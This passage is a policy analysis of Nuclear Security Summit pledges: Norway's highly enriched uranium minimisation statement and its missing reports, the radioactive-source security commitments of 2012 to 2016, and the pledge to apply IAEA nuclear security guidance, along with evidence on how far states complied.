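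It is harder to show that the statement influenced any other state. Poland had not signed but was already removing its HEU. It sent 53 kg to Russia in September 2014, in the tenth such shipment since 2006, and had promised to finish in 2016. Kazakhstan sent 10 kg of fresh HEU fuel to Russia that September and 36 kg of spent fuel the following January, and committed to removing the remaining 50 kg or so of research reactor fuel. The National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan (2025) announced that highly enriched spent fuel from its IVG.1M reactor had been placed in a purpose-built silo while Kazakh and American teams worked out what to do with it permanently. The fuel is now better protected, but Kazakhstan still cannot join the list because the fuel remains in the country.

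### Norway's plan and its escape clauses

Norway's 2016 statement was an attempt to cover the whole subject. After the summit it became an IAEA circular, INFCIRC/912, with 21 initial subscribers, and other states could join by letter. The IAEA's *Communication dated 30 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Norway* (2017) has the full text, with four commitments:

| Commitment | What subscribers undertook | Main condition |
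|---|---|---|
| No new uses | Avoid HEU in new civilian reactors, ship propulsion and isotope production | "to the extent practicable" |
| Reactors | Convert or shut down all civilian reactors that use HEU | "as soon as economically and technically feasible" |
| Stocks | Return civilian HEU to its country of origin, dispose of it or dilute it to LEU | Where feasible, and where there is a workable alternative to HEU |
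| Medical isotopes | Use only LEU targets for Mo-99 by the end of 2017 | "where technically possible" |

Subscribers also made smaller pledges under each heading. They would support the development of dense LEU fuels, share their experience "within appropriate conditions" and, "where practicable", continue to declare more HEU surplus and dilute it. They would export HEU only for making needed isotopes, to a facility that had promised to take steps towards conversion, or for disposal.

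Every main commitment was conditional, and in most cases the subscriber itself would judge whether the condition was met. The conditions were reasonable, since some conversions were impossible in 2016 and governments could hardly promise to develop the fuel they required. But they make a breach very hard to prove. A subscriber could keep an HEU reactor running for twenty years and say, perhaps truthfully, that conversion was not yet feasible. Only the isotope commitment had a date, and it applied to an industry that was already converting.

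Many subscribers had little or nothing to convert. Eight of the 21 (Chile, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Georgia, Mexico, Romania, South Korea and Sweden) had already signed the 2014 statement as countries free of HEU, so their main obligation was to avoid using it again. Belgium, France and Germany, three of the five partners in the fuel project, did not subscribe, although the text names that project as something to support.

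### The reports that did not come

Yearly reports on stocks of highly enriched uranium could have made up for the vague wording. They would have let anyone check whether a government's stock had gone down, even if nobody could say whether it had converted its reactors as fast as "feasible".

The subscribers attached a reporting template. Each state would list its current civilian HEU stocks in kilograms, by type of site, along with the HEU it had sent abroad or diluted and the reactors it had converted or shut down. The template emphasized quantities that IAEA guidance places in its top two categories for protection. The first report was due by 1 May 2017 and could cover past years. After that, each state would update its figures by 1 March every year.

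Almost none of the subscribers reported. In June 2024, the IAEA's list of additions to the circular had four entries. Two were letters from new subscribers, Malaysia and Luxembourg, both in 2018. (Malaysia joined this and seven other circulars in a single letter, so it was probably not singling out HEU.) The other two were reports, from Norway in July 2019 and Australia in January 2020, and no others seem to have followed. If the original 21 subscribers had all reported on time, there would have been 168 reports by June 2024.

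Norway itself was more than two years late. Australia's report, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication dated 23 January 2020 received from the Permanent Mission of Australia* (2020), is a table with two rows. Australia had 2,726 grams of uranium-235 in unirradiated HEU, in storage or for research, and 20 grams in irradiated HEU, mostly in radiation detectors and storage. The figures are for June 2019, although the template asked for the end of the calendar year, and the report doesn't cover removals or conversions. But it shows clearly how much material Australia had, and it can't have taken long to write.

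Some of the other subscribers have an excuse for not reporting. Those without HEU may have seen no point in reporting a zero, and the United Kingdom already publishes its civilian HEU every year under an older arrangement, INFCIRC/549, which covers mainly plutonium. France and Germany do the same, so two of the main holdouts from Norway's statement are more open about their civilian HEU than most of the states that signed it. The United States surely had the most to report of any subscriber, but it is not on the list of those that did.

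Two small changes to the text between the summit and the circular may have made this easier. The IAEA version dropped the end-of-2016 deadline for setting up the reporting system, and it dropped the 2018 review conference. Norway did host a symposium on HEU in June 2018. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Laura Holgate gives remarks at HEU Symposium in Norway* (2018) quotes Holgate, by then at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, as saying there that the number of countries holding HEU had fallen from 50 to 21 in a couple of decades. But no subscriber had yet filed a report through the IAEA, so participants had no common set of figures for reviewing the pledge itself.

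Recruitment has also stalled. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a professional body in Vienna, keeps a page on each circular. Its page *Minimising the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* still listed 23 subscribers in December 2025, the original 21 plus Malaysia and Luxembourg. In 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still suggesting that governments use the next treaty conference to announce their participation.

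### How much HEU the subscribers hold

A count of 23 subscribers gives little idea of how much material the pledge covers. A better measure is the share of the world's civilian HEU that they hold, but one can only estimate it within limits, because only three countries report their civilian HEU each year under INFCIRC/549. Their figures for the end of 2024 are:

| Country | Civilian HEU | Subscriber to INFCIRC/912 |
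|---|---|---|
| France | 5,363 kg | No |
| Germany | about 1,380 kg | No |
| United Kingdom | 637 kg | Yes |

Together they had about 7,380 kg, of which the United Kingdom, the only subscriber among them, had 8.6%. France's stock was 6 kg smaller than a year earlier and the United Kingdom's was 1 kg larger, so neither was shrinking noticeably.

The world share depends mostly on the United States, which subscribed, and Russia, which did not. Both report their civilian plutonium under the same arrangement but not their civilian HEU. Let *A* be the American stock and *R* the Russian one, in tonnes. If we leave out countries that publish no comparable figure, the subscribers' share is

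(*A* + 0.64) / (*A* + *R* + 7.38).

If *A* and *R* were both 10 tonnes, the subscribers would hold 39% of the total. If both were 20 tonnes, they would hold 44%. These amounts are illustrations, not estimates of the real stocks. The subscribers would hold more than half only if the American stock were at least 6.1 tonnes larger than the Russian one. Counting other holders would change the share somewhat; for example, Kazakhstan's fuel would lower it, and any Canadian or Dutch stocks would raise it.

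The subscribers therefore hold less than half of the world's civilian HEU, unless the United States has considerably more of it than Russia. The United States holds nearly all of the subscribers' share, and the other 22 hold only a small fraction. The calculation excludes military HEU, including fuel for naval reactors.

Russia is the most important holdout. The International Panel on Fissile Materials described it in 2017 as the largest user of HEU in civilian applications. France is the next most important, judging by published stocks. In 2014 the French government said it supported minimising HEU in isotope production when technically and economically feasible. Norway later used similar wording, so the strictness of the text is unlikely to explain France's absence.

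Germany's absence is easier to understand, because it had been buying newly produced HEU from Russia for a research reactor. A promise to convert that reactor would have raised questions even with an escape clause. If that is why Germany stayed out, the conditions in Norway's text weakened the pledge without bringing in the states they would have helped most.

Progress has been slow among countries with HEU generally. When experts met in Oslo in March 2026, 24 countries still had weapons-usable material of some kind, and by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's count, no country had eliminated its last civilian HEU since Nigeria, a subscriber to the pledge, did so in 2018. Shortly after the meeting, Venezuela shipped out its remaining HEU, which outsiders had not generally known it had. Venezuela had not taken part in the summits or subscribed to the pledge.

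### Norway's own HEU

Norway is one of the countries that still have highly enriched uranium. Its case is a useful test of the escape clauses because it wrote the pledge, wanted to comply and had an American partner willing to help.

The United States supplied the material, enriched to about 90%, in the 1960s for experiments with fuel that combined uranium and thorium. Lyseid Authen and Sekse (2025) report in *A collaborative approach to the treatment of the Norwegian exotic HEU-materials* that talks on returning it from Norway began in 2014, but American facilities could not accept fuel containing thorium, and separating the thorium from the uranium would have required another process. The US Department of Energy instead proposed treating the material there with a mobile plant, the Mobile Melt-Consolidate system.

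The plant dilutes the HEU with natural or depleted uranium, a process called down-blending, and melts the mixture with stainless steel. Diluting uranium from 90% enrichment to below 20% takes at least 3.6 kg of natural uranium for every kilogram of HEU. Treating the material on site also reduces transport, according to World Nuclear News' *US, Norway work together to eliminate HEU*. Norway's minister of trade and industry hoped that other countries with leftover material that is difficult to handle could use the same technology.

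The two governments signed a memorandum on the project in 2021. Small-scale dilution was then planned to begin in 2022, according to the US Department of Energy's *United States and Norway move ahead with plan*. It did not begin that year, and in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement on minimization of highly enriched uranium* (2024), the partners said they intended to start before the end of 2024. By February 2025 they had made eight test melts, all without HEU, and hoped to make the first with HEU by the end of March.

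Some of the problems were ordinary. In one test a temperature sensor failed at 1,300°C, probably because the insulation on its wire had melted. The crucibles cracked, at first because a steel cylinder expanded and pressed against them, and later because they cooled too fast. The first planned melt with HEU would use only 2.7 grams of the uranium-thorium material, with 13 grams of natural uranium and 7 kg of steel. The next two would use about 84 grams each. The Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina had to build and test the full-size plant separately before it could be assembled in Norway. The project's schedule ran to 2028 and included a building permit from the local council and four approvals from DSA, the Norwegian regulator.

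Norway still had HEU in 2026, when it told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it was working with the United States to reduce its "own limited HEU holdings" (Norway, 2026). These delays seem to have occurred because the work was not yet technically feasible, which is the situation the escape clauses were meant to cover. Norway has been fairly open about the delays, though mostly in conference talks and press releases rather than in the yearly reports it had designed.

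The organisation in charge may also change soon. The Institute for Energy Technology owns the HEU and runs the dilution project, but Norway's research reactors have closed, and the institute is due to hand over its nuclear sites to a state agency, Norwegian Nuclear Decommissioning (NND). In October 2026 the agency applied for a licence to take over Kjeller, where the institute had prepared the test melts (World Nuclear News, *NND applies to take over Kjeller nuclear facilities*, 2026).

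## Pledges to secure radioactive sources

Fewer than 25 countries still had highly enriched uranium in 2016, but more than 100 had radioactive sources, at thousands of sites, according to *Radiological Security Progress Report*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) by Bieniawski, Iliopulos and Nalabandian (2016). A source is usually sealed in a capsule. Hospitals use cobalt-60 to treat tumours and caesium-137 to irradiate blood before transfusions, and industrial firms use iridium-192 to inspect materials for hidden flaws. The IAEA ranks sources in five categories by how badly they can injure people. A few minutes next to an unshielded Category 1 source can be fatal.

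Bieniawski and colleagues write that if terrorists used a source in a dirty bomb, any immediate deaths would probably come mostly from the ordinary explosive. The radioactive material would raise some people's risk of cancer and could contaminate anything from a single building to several square miles, at a cost of billions of dollars. A crude nuclear bomb, by contrast, would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties.

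Radioactive sources can also kill without being used in a bomb. In 1987 two people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke into an empty clinic and tried to steal an abandoned caesium-137 treatment machine for scrap. They ruptured the capsule that held the caesium, a junkyard owner bought some of the parts, and several families took home glowing fragments the size of rice grains. At least four people died, and the authorities checked more than 112,000 people for contamination.

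Scrap value still attracts thieves, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In 2025, 34 countries reported 236 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material outside proper control, up from 147 in 2024. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) attributes the increase to retrospective reporting, so control may not be getting worse.

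The main treaty on nuclear security does not cover radioactive sources. An analyst for the European Leadership Network, a think tank, pointed out after the last summit that only a voluntary IAEA Code of Conduct from 2003 covers them. Groups of states tried to improve on this with three gift baskets, led by Germany in 2012, the United States in 2014 and France in 2016.

### From "should" to a deadline

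Germany's *Security of radioactive sources* (2012) mostly explains the problem. It argues that sources are harder to protect than nuclear material because they are almost everywhere, often in buildings open to the public, and because they travel in many small shipments. Germany alone had about 100,000 sealed sources, 7,000 of them highly radioactive.

The gift basket from Germany and its 23 co-sponsors hardly went further than the Seoul communiqué. Its remedies started from four things that the communiqué already encouraged states to do, and added some advice on how to do them. It says only that states "should establish national registers" of their most radioactive sources and keep existing registers up to date. They should also exchange information quickly when a source goes missing, and deal jointly with sources that nobody needs any more, for instance by leasing sources instead of selling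 them. Cann and colleagues described these in 2014 as actions that the signatories "will take", but no signatory had committed to any of them.

Some countries made progress on registers anyway. Ten set up or expanded one between 2010 and early 2014, and Cann and colleagues name five signatories among them. Since 24 of the 53 summit participants had signed, one would expect about five signatories among the ten if signing had made no difference.

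The Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Enhancing Radiological Security* (2014) was much firmer. In it, 23 states declared their "commitment to secure IAEA Category 1 sources" within their territory by 2016. They said they would pay particular attention to having an independent regulator, a plan for the whole life of each source, a plan for finding lost sources, a threat assessment with a national response plan, protection at each site, and a rapid response to intruders. Signatories "may consider" further practices, such as stricter access controls and remotely monitored alarms.

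The pledge's main weakness was that "secure" was vague. The signatories promised to secure their sources "consistent with" the Code of Conduct, which sets out general principles and doesn't specify, for example, how long a door must withstand a break-in. Two governments could therefore protect the same kind of machine very differently and both claim to have kept the pledge. The deadline, "by 2016", was also slightly ambiguous, although Bieniawski and colleagues took it to mean by the end of that year.

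### Who signed which version

Membership changed a lot between the three texts. Cann and colleagues list nine new signatories for 2014, but the correct number is eight, because they include Germany, which had led the 2012 statement and is named at the top of that text.

| | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the previous version too | 15 states | 16 states |
| Signed the previous version but not this one | Finland, Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines, Poland, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Thailand | Algeria, Armenia, Georgia, Japan, New Zealand, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
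| Had signed in 2012 and returned | – | Finland, Philippines, Poland, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland, Thailand |
| Signed for the first time | Algeria, Armenia, Georgia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | Belgium, Chile, France, Israel, Romania |
| Total | 23 | 28 |

Seven of the nine states that left in 2014 signed again in 2016, when the pledge had no deadline, which makes it more likely that the deadline had deterred some of them. Finland, the Philippines, Poland and Spain also signed the 2014 pledge to apply IAEA guidance, in which they accepted the same Code of Conduct without a deadline, so they can't have objected much to the Code itself. But seven states that had accepted the deadline did not sign the looser 2016 text, so some of the turnover must have had other causes.

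Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Brazil signed none of the three pledges, but the countries outside the summits may matter just as much for securing sources. Bieniawski and colleagues calculate that the 23 states with a deadline were only 14% of the IAEA's members. Nearly every country has radioactive sources, so even a pledge signed by all 53 summit participants would have left most countries out.

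### Whether the 23 met the deadline

The best evidence of compliance is a forecast that Bieniawski and colleagues published in March 2016, nine months before the deadline. They drew on summit documents, reports to the IAEA, and answers to a questionnaire they sent to all 23 governments in June 2015. By their count, 22 states had secured their Category 1 sources or would do so by the end of 2016. The remaining state, the Czech Republic, was still working on it.

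Nobody seems to have published a count after the deadline passed, so we don't know that 22 of the 23 countries did what they regarded as securing their sources, though most probably did. The forecast combined countries that had finished with countries that expected to finish, and it relied heavily on governments' own reports. The study also had close ties to two of the governments it assessed. Britain's Foreign Office paid for it, and Bieniawski had previously run the American government's programme for removing and securing such material abroad. An international panel of 12 experts advised on the questions and the rating system. Their advice gives some protection against bias but does not verify the answers.

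The answers on particular measures were less impressive than the total:

| Measure | States that had it, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| National strategy for regaining control of abandoned sources and protecting vulnerable ones | 19 |
| Plan for notifying neighbouring countries about missing sources | 18 |
| Threat assessment and national response plan | 18 |
| Arrangements to help other states recover lost or stolen material | 16 |

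Five of the 23 states had not completed a threat assessment and response plan, one of the six activities in the pledge. Only one state was off track overall, so at least four of the five counted as having met the deadline or being on course to meet it. They may have finished in time, but it is hard to judge how much protection a hospital needs before assessing who might attack it.

Hardly anybody outside the governments could check whether states had kept the pledge, since the IAEA sends reviewers only on request. States can report on how they apply the Code at a meeting every three years, but attendance and reports are both voluntary. Cann and colleagues instead looked at which signatories had notified the IAEA that they supported the Code. All 23 had, but by September 2014 five of them (Germany, Hungary, Italy, Morocco and the Netherlands) had not done the same for the additional guidance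 on imports and exports. The IAEA does not publish the dates of these notifications, so there was no way to tell whether the pledge had prompted any of them. A notification is also only a letter, which a country can send without making its radioactive sources more secure.

The United States was better placed to know about some of the other countries because it helped lower-income ones carry out the pledge. It inspected buildings with Category 1 sources, recommended improvements and checked the results afterwards. It didn't publish those checks country by country, and there are good reasons not to reveal which hospitals are poorly secured. This pledge was harder to check than the isotope pledge, which concerned only a few factories, because outsiders would have needed access to the security arrangements of thousands of buildings.

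At least the lead state, the United States, took the goal seriously. It budgeted $68 million for fiscal year 2015 to help secure all its own Category 1 material by the end of 2016. According to the White House's *United States National Progress Report* (2016), it recovered 12,958 sources at home in the two years after the pledge and improved security at 115 buildings in 34 countries. Operators of 82% of the American buildings with Category 1 sources had volunteered for extra practices of the kind the pledge made optional. The White House gave no matching figure for the basic commitment. Some of this work would have happened without the pledge, since the recovery programme was much older and had collected a million curies of radioactive material by 2014.

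### The turn to disposal and replacement

France's text dealt mainly with what to do with sources at the end of their useful lives, how the countries that export them should cooperate, and how to replace them with machines that need no radioactive material. It contained little about locks and guards. The IAEA circulated it to all its members as INFCIRC/910, under the title *Joint Statement on Strengthening the Security of High Activity Sealed Radioactive Sources* (2017), with the names of 28 states and Interpol.

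These were sensible subjects. The Goiânia accident involved a failure of disposal, because the clinic had left its machine behind when it moved. Bieniawski and colleagues note that high disposal costs and a lack of storage sites still lead some owners to abandon sources, even in countries with regulations. An exporting country can take a source back or help to store it, but only if the importing country cooperates. A state's promise about its own territory, like the one in 2014, would therefore have covered only part of the problem.

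The commitments were much weaker than in 2014. The signatories "affirm their commitment to encourage and support" the effort through 11 activities. Nine of these consist of encouraging others, mostly the IAEA or its members in general, to look for gaps in the existing rules, write guidance, fund research or exchange information. The other two were to promote safe storage and disposal, and to help countries, on request and "to the extent feasible", deal with old sources the signatories had exported. The pledge set no deadline, and its definition of a high-activity source could vary with the topic and the forum, whereas the 2014 pledge used the well-understood term "Category 1".

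The signatories were most cautious about replacement. They called it a "long-term non-prescriptive objective" and added that nobody should read it as limiting a state's choice of technology. They promised to report periodically on their progress, but through the same voluntary meetings on the Code of Conduct.

Some accounts overstated the text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) said that the signatories had pledged to strengthen the law on sources, for example by developing binding standards, but they had only encouraged the IAEA to produce "guidance and recommendations". Later that year, *Strengthening the Security of Radiological Sources* (Bieniawski, Iliopulos and Nalabandian, 2016) reported that states could not even agree on a forum for discussing a convention. It called for a new worldwide effort, again with a deadline, to secure the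 most vulnerable sources within three to four years.

The IAEA later met one of the signatories' requests by issuing guidance on managing disused sources. But the agency had been considering such guidance before the summit and had a text well under way by the end of 2016, so the signatories can at most have helped it along.

### Replacing caesium-137

Caesium-137 is the obvious source to replace first. The caesium in blood irradiators is usually a powdered salt, which spreads easily, as it did in Goiânia. X-ray machines can also irradiate blood, and they contain no radioactive material to steal. Cobalt-60 in cancer treatment is harder to replace. The alternative is a linear accelerator, which makes X-rays with electricity. Rich countries have largely switched, but accelerators are expensive and need trained staff and regular maintenance, so many poorer countries still use cobalt.

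Individual governments promised more on caesium than the group did. Norway had ordered hospitals to phase out caesium blood irradiators by 2015, and 13 of them went back to their manufacturer in Canada. By the last summit, X-ray technology had replaced all of Norway's Category 1 caesium sources, according to its *National Progress Report* (2016). The United States pledged to work with industry to replace 34 caesium blood irradiators by 2020. Both pledges were house gifts, with a number or a date that somebody could check. The French-led group could have asked each of its 28 signatories to name its own figure, without requiring them to agree on a common one.

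Nobody seems to publish a count of the caesium devices that the signatories have together replaced since then, but the available evidence suggests there is still a lot to do. *The 2023 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2023), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, still urged countries to commit to replacing their high-activity sources and warned that many countries did not legally require adequate protection for them.

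INFCIRC/910 has gained only three subscribers. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 30 December 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission of France* records letters from Malaysia, Slovenia and Luxembourg, all in 2018. That brought the total to 31 states, and WINS's *Radioactive Source Security* listed the same 31 in May 2026. Governments have continued to work on the subject in other ways, such as a joint statement by the American nuclear security agency and the European Commission in May 2024. According to World Nuclear News' *US, EC bodies call for enhanced security of radioactive sources* (2024), the two bodies stressed that sites with radioactive sources depend on local police to stop a theft and need to plan with the police for one.

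The United States may also be moving away from part of its own 2014 text. The first activity listed there is supporting a regulator that is "effectively independent" and can enforce security at sites. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials* (2025) warns that recent executive orders have attacked the independence of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and told it to rewrite its rules, including those on security. The orders were meant to make it easier to build nuclear power plants, so the rules on hospital sources may not change much. But the commission regulates those sources too, and the 23 signatories never set up a way to raise such a concern with one another.

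## The pledge to apply IAEA guidance

The 2014 pledge on radioactive sources took its standard from an IAEA document, the Code of Conduct. Another gift basket at the same summit, "Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation", took its standards from nearly all of the IAEA's main guidance on nuclear security. In it, 35 states led by the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States promised to apply the Code and the agency's recommendations on protecting nuclear material, nuclear plants and radioactive sources.

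### Turning advice into a promise

The top level of the IAEA's guidance is a document of fundamentals, which sets out what a national system for nuclear security should contain. The next level is three sets of recommendations, on nuclear material and plants, on other radioactive material, and on material that has escaped official control. More detailed guides come below those. The IAEA's Board of Governors had approved the fundamentals, and experts from more than 40 countries had prepared the recommendations, so governments already broadly agreed on the content, but they were not obliged to follow it.

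A treaty could have made the guidance binding, but the last treaty change on nuclear security, adopted in 2005, still wasn't in force. The lead states instead asked other governments to promise one another that they would "meet the intent" of the recommendations. The Dutch government's covering note explicitly leaves the guidance non-binding and lets each signatory follow it as it sees fit (reproduced in French in the IAEA's *Communication reçue des Pays-Bas concernant le renforcement de la mise en œuvre*, 2014). But a government that took the promise seriously would write the guidance into its own regulations, which would bind the companies that run its nuclear plants.

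The phrase "meet the intent" also allowed a country to reject a recommendation and reasonably argue that it was achieving the same purpose in another way. A promise to follow every recommendation would have been awkward even for the Netherlands, which had rejected some of them.

### The four commitments

NTI's *Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence*, written in spring 2016, works out what each of the pledge's four commitments would involve in practice:

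| Commitment | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|
| Subscribe to the fundamentals | Name the responsible authorities, set up licensing and oversight, define offences and penalties |
| Meet the intent of the recommendations and the Code | Update its rules on guarding and accounting for material in use, in storage and in transit |
| Keep improving through self-assessment and peer review | Test its security regularly, invite outside reviewers, act on their advice and invite a follow-up review |
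| Ensure that responsible managers and staff are "demonstrably competent" | Set requirements for training and qualifications |

The first two are the least precise. Herbach (2014), in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative*, argues that a state "subscribing" to principles must accept them as part of its own system, not just acknowledge that they matter. The recommendations are more specific and cover, for example, the "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers that a plant's defences must be able to stop. But each state decided how much of the recommendations it had to adopt.

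Herbach suggests that governments could require a plant's security personnel to hold certificates as a condition of its licence. WINS had just begun to offer such certificates online. Cann and colleagues report that by March 2015 nobody had raised the subject with the nuclear industry as part of the pledge. Canada's 2016 gift basket on certified training later did more to advance the commitment on staff.

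The signatories also intended to take "one or more" of 14 further actions. Cann and colleagues write that the signatories agreed to do so before the 2016 summit, but the text sets no deadline, so this may have been an informal understanding. Some of the actions require money or people, such as paying into the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund or lending experts for reviews. Herbach singles these two out as useful, because voluntary contributions paid for the vast majority of the agency's work on nuclear security and there were too few reviewers. Other actions, such as better cooperation with nearby states, are so broad that almost any government could claim to be taking them. Training is also on the list, and 28 of the 35 signatories signed the gift basket on training centres at the same summit, so most had probably met this requirement by the day they signed.

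### From gift basket to IAEA circular

The guidance was meant for every IAEA member, and the summits were about to end. The lead states therefore moved the pledge to the IAEA in Vienna, using a simple procedure:

1. On 9 October 2014 the Dutch mission in Vienna sent the IAEA a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, on behalf of all 35 signatories. It asked the agency to bring the statement to the attention of all its members.
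2. On 22 October the agency issued the note and the statement as a numbered circular, INFCIRC/869.
3. Any IAEA member that wants to join sends the agency a note verbale of its own and asks it to circulate that note to the other members.
4. A subscriber can then write to the IAEA's Director General about what it has done, and the agency may share the letter with other states.

The IAEA circulated the text for information only. Its members did not have to vote on it, so a state that disliked the pledge could not block it, as had been the case at the summits. The original signatories did not have to approve newcomers, and a state that had never been invited to a summit could join on the same terms as the United States.

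Several later gift baskets became circulars in the same way, and governments still use the method. In 2024 the United States used INFCIRC/1217 to open a statement on nuclear security and the growth of nuclear energy to all members. The circular encourages new subscribers to notify the United States as well as the agency, so the lead state at least knows who has joined. INFCIRC/869 asks only that they notify the agency.

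### Who has joined since

In March 2015 Cann and colleagues found that no new states had yet subscribed to the circular and that none of the original 35 had sent in a report on what it had done, although six states had mentioned their commitment at an IAEA Board meeting the previous September. Several other states had expressed interest, and a small group of signatories was considering an information session to answer their questions.

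Four states are known to have joined later. Jordan was the first, on 13 November 2015, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Fact Sheet*. China joined at the 2016 summit, which the European Leadership Network considered an important achievement because China was building about half of the world's new nuclear plants. India announced its decision at the same summit and confirmed it in the IAEA's *Communication of 20 June 2016 from the Permanent Mission of India* (2016). Switzerland followed with the IAEA's *Communication dated 7 February 2020 received from the Permanent Mission of Switzerland* (2020).

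That makes at least 39 subscribers, fewer than a quarter of the IAEA's members. There seems to be no official total, and the available lists differ. WINS's *Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation* names 36 countries: the original 35 and Switzerland. The IAEA's page for the circular, *Communication Received from the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2014), also shows Switzerland as the only addition. India's letter is missing from that page because the agency gave it a separate number, INFCIRC/897. In April 2016, Rajeswari Rajagopalan counted 38 subscribers in the Belfer Center's *India and the Nuclear Security Summit*, a total that fits the original 35 plus Jordan, China and India.

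All four newcomers had taken part in the summits. The circular was meant to open the pledge to countries that had not, but there is no sign that any of those countries joined. Three of the four newcomers signed up, or announced that they would, in the five months ending with the final summit, so the approaching summit probably influenced their decision more than the circular did.

Recruitment then almost stopped. NTI (2023) was still urging governments to subscribe in October 2023. It also found that only two countries with nuclear facilities, Slovenia and Switzerland, had made new political commitments to good practice in nuclear security since 2020, and both had joined the circular on insider threats.

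### Peer reviews as a means of checking

The third commitment is the easiest to check, because outsiders can find out whether a state has invited reviewers. The IAEA's main review service is the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends teams of experts from other member countries. They compare the host country's rules, or the protection of a particular site, with the international guidance and recommend improvements. The government decides how to respond, and can later invite a follow-up mission to review the results.

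Governments seem to follow the advice. Bart Dal, a former Dutch coordinator for nuclear security who had served on such teams, said in the Arms Control Association's *States Commit to Nuclear Rules at Summit* (2014) that there was "no example of a country that did not follow up on the recommendations". But the teams go only to countries that ask for them, and those countries are the most likely to follow the advice.

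Herbach calls these reviews the only international measure of whether states follow the guidance, but they are limited. The pledge commits states to host reviews "periodically", without specifying how often. A government chooses when to invite a team and can ask it to look at just one facility, presumably one it expects to do well. The findings are usually confidential because they describe weaknesses, so other governments may learn that a review took place but not how the country did. NTI's guide suggests publishing the main findings with the sensitive details removed.

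Around the time of signing, the pledge's signatories invited more reviews than other states did. Cann and colleagues, using the IAEA's report for July 2013 to June 2014, list missions to Australia, South Korea and the United States, requests for follow-up missions from Norway and the United Kingdom, and new requests from Canada and Japan. Armenia, Belgium and Indonesia were due to receive missions later in 2014. All ten countries except Indonesia had signed the pledge, although signatories made up only about a fifth of the IAEA's members.

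This is poor evidence that the pledge led to reviews, because most of that year came before the summit. More likely, governments already comfortable with outside reviewers were happy to sign. Testing for an effect would require comparing subscribers with other states before and after 2014, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that more and more countries requested reviews, but in 2014 Herbach had already noted a rising trend. NTI (2024) records a follow-up mission to Japan in April 2024, which fits the pledge's term "periodically". But Japan had asked for its first review at about the time the pledge was made, so it too may already have been comfortable with outside reviewers.

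Rajagopalan writes that India had shied away from hosting missions, and subscribing to the pledge meant accepting them. A mission to India would therefore be much stronger evidence that the pledge mattered than another one to Australia.

More missions would also need more reviewers. In 2014 some experts and summit participants doubted that the IAEA could handle a large increase. Dal argued that money and agency staff were only part of the problem, because countries also had to keep training experts to send.

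### Whether it was the most important gift basket

Herbach called the pledge "arguably the most significant" result of the Hague summit. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, more cautiously called it "a significant step toward a firmer global nuclear security framework" in the Belfer Center's *Progress at The Hague Nuclear Security Summit*. There is a good case for this view, because most gift baskets dealt with one material or activity, while this one covered a country's whole system for civilian material. Kenneth Brill, a former US ambassador to the IAEA, told the Arms Control Association that the signatories were also "implicitly recognizing international responsibility" for something governments usually treat as their own business.

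The main objection is that nobody can check whether a state has met the "intent" of a recommendation. As Herbach, who supported the pledge, explains, each set of recommendations has a section on its purpose, and together these purposes amount to helping states build an appropriate and effective security system. No outside body monitors the pledge, so each state decides whether its own system is appropriate and effective. A government could therefore declare the commitment fulfilled after changing very little. Bunn pointed out that the world still had no rule setting a minimum level of security for nuclear weapons or the material to make them.

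Reports from the subscribers would have helped, but the pledge did not require any. At the 2016 summit, 17 states, 14 of them subscribers, offered a voluntary template for combining several kinds of nuclear security report in one document. According to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Consolidated Reporting*, the growing number of requests for information was a burden and governments made too little use of the existing channels. Herbach found that very few parties to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material had told the IAEA about the laws that give effect to it, even though the treaty requires them to.

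The other big objection in 2014 was that important countries had not signed. Brill wanted India and Pakistan to join because their stocks of weapons material were growing, and China and Russia because they had large stocks and ought to lead. This objection is weaker now that China and India have subscribed. Six of the eight summit participants with nuclear weapons have now joined, up from four, but Russia and Pakistan have not. The guidance also applies only to civilian material, so it would not have covered Russia's military stock even if Russia had signed. Herbach suggested that nuclear-armed states could choose to apply the same guidance to their military material.

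The sponsors were in an awkward position too, because the United States and South Korea were asking others to go beyond their legal obligations when they had not yet ratified the 2005 treaty amendment themselves. By Herbach's count, eight of the 35 signatories were not parties to it. Herbach worried that the pledge might distract governments from ratifying, but the amendment still entered into force in 2016. NTI's guide points out that the amendment contains principles similar to the IAEA's fundamentals. Much of the first commitment is therefore now law for the amendment's parties.

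Frans Timmermans, the Dutch foreign minister, said the pledge was meant to "eliminate weak links" and build confidence between countries. The sponsors did not claim that outsiders could verify it. The Dutch covering note treats security as each state's own responsibility, and argues that a public promise to follow the guidance should improve security and set an example. In 2016 the American government similarly wrote that public commitments assure others that nuclear material is secure. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, spoke of the "closest thing we have to international standards", which Herbach takes to mean the IAEA guidelines and the Arms Control Association takes to mean the pledge itself. Herbach also expects that as more countries commit to the guidelines, governments will find it harder to justify doing something else.

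The pledge does more to build confidence between governments than to fix weak links. A government that invites reviewers and publishes its rules gives others some reason to trust it, even if they can't verify everything. But the pledge doesn't strengthen weak links in countries that haven't signed. The strongest point in the sponsors' favour is that two of the four most important holdouts joined within about two years, when they might well have refused a text with inspections or fixed minimum standards. The pledge was probably the most important gift basket, judged by the range of security it covered, but the isotope pledge has much clearer results.

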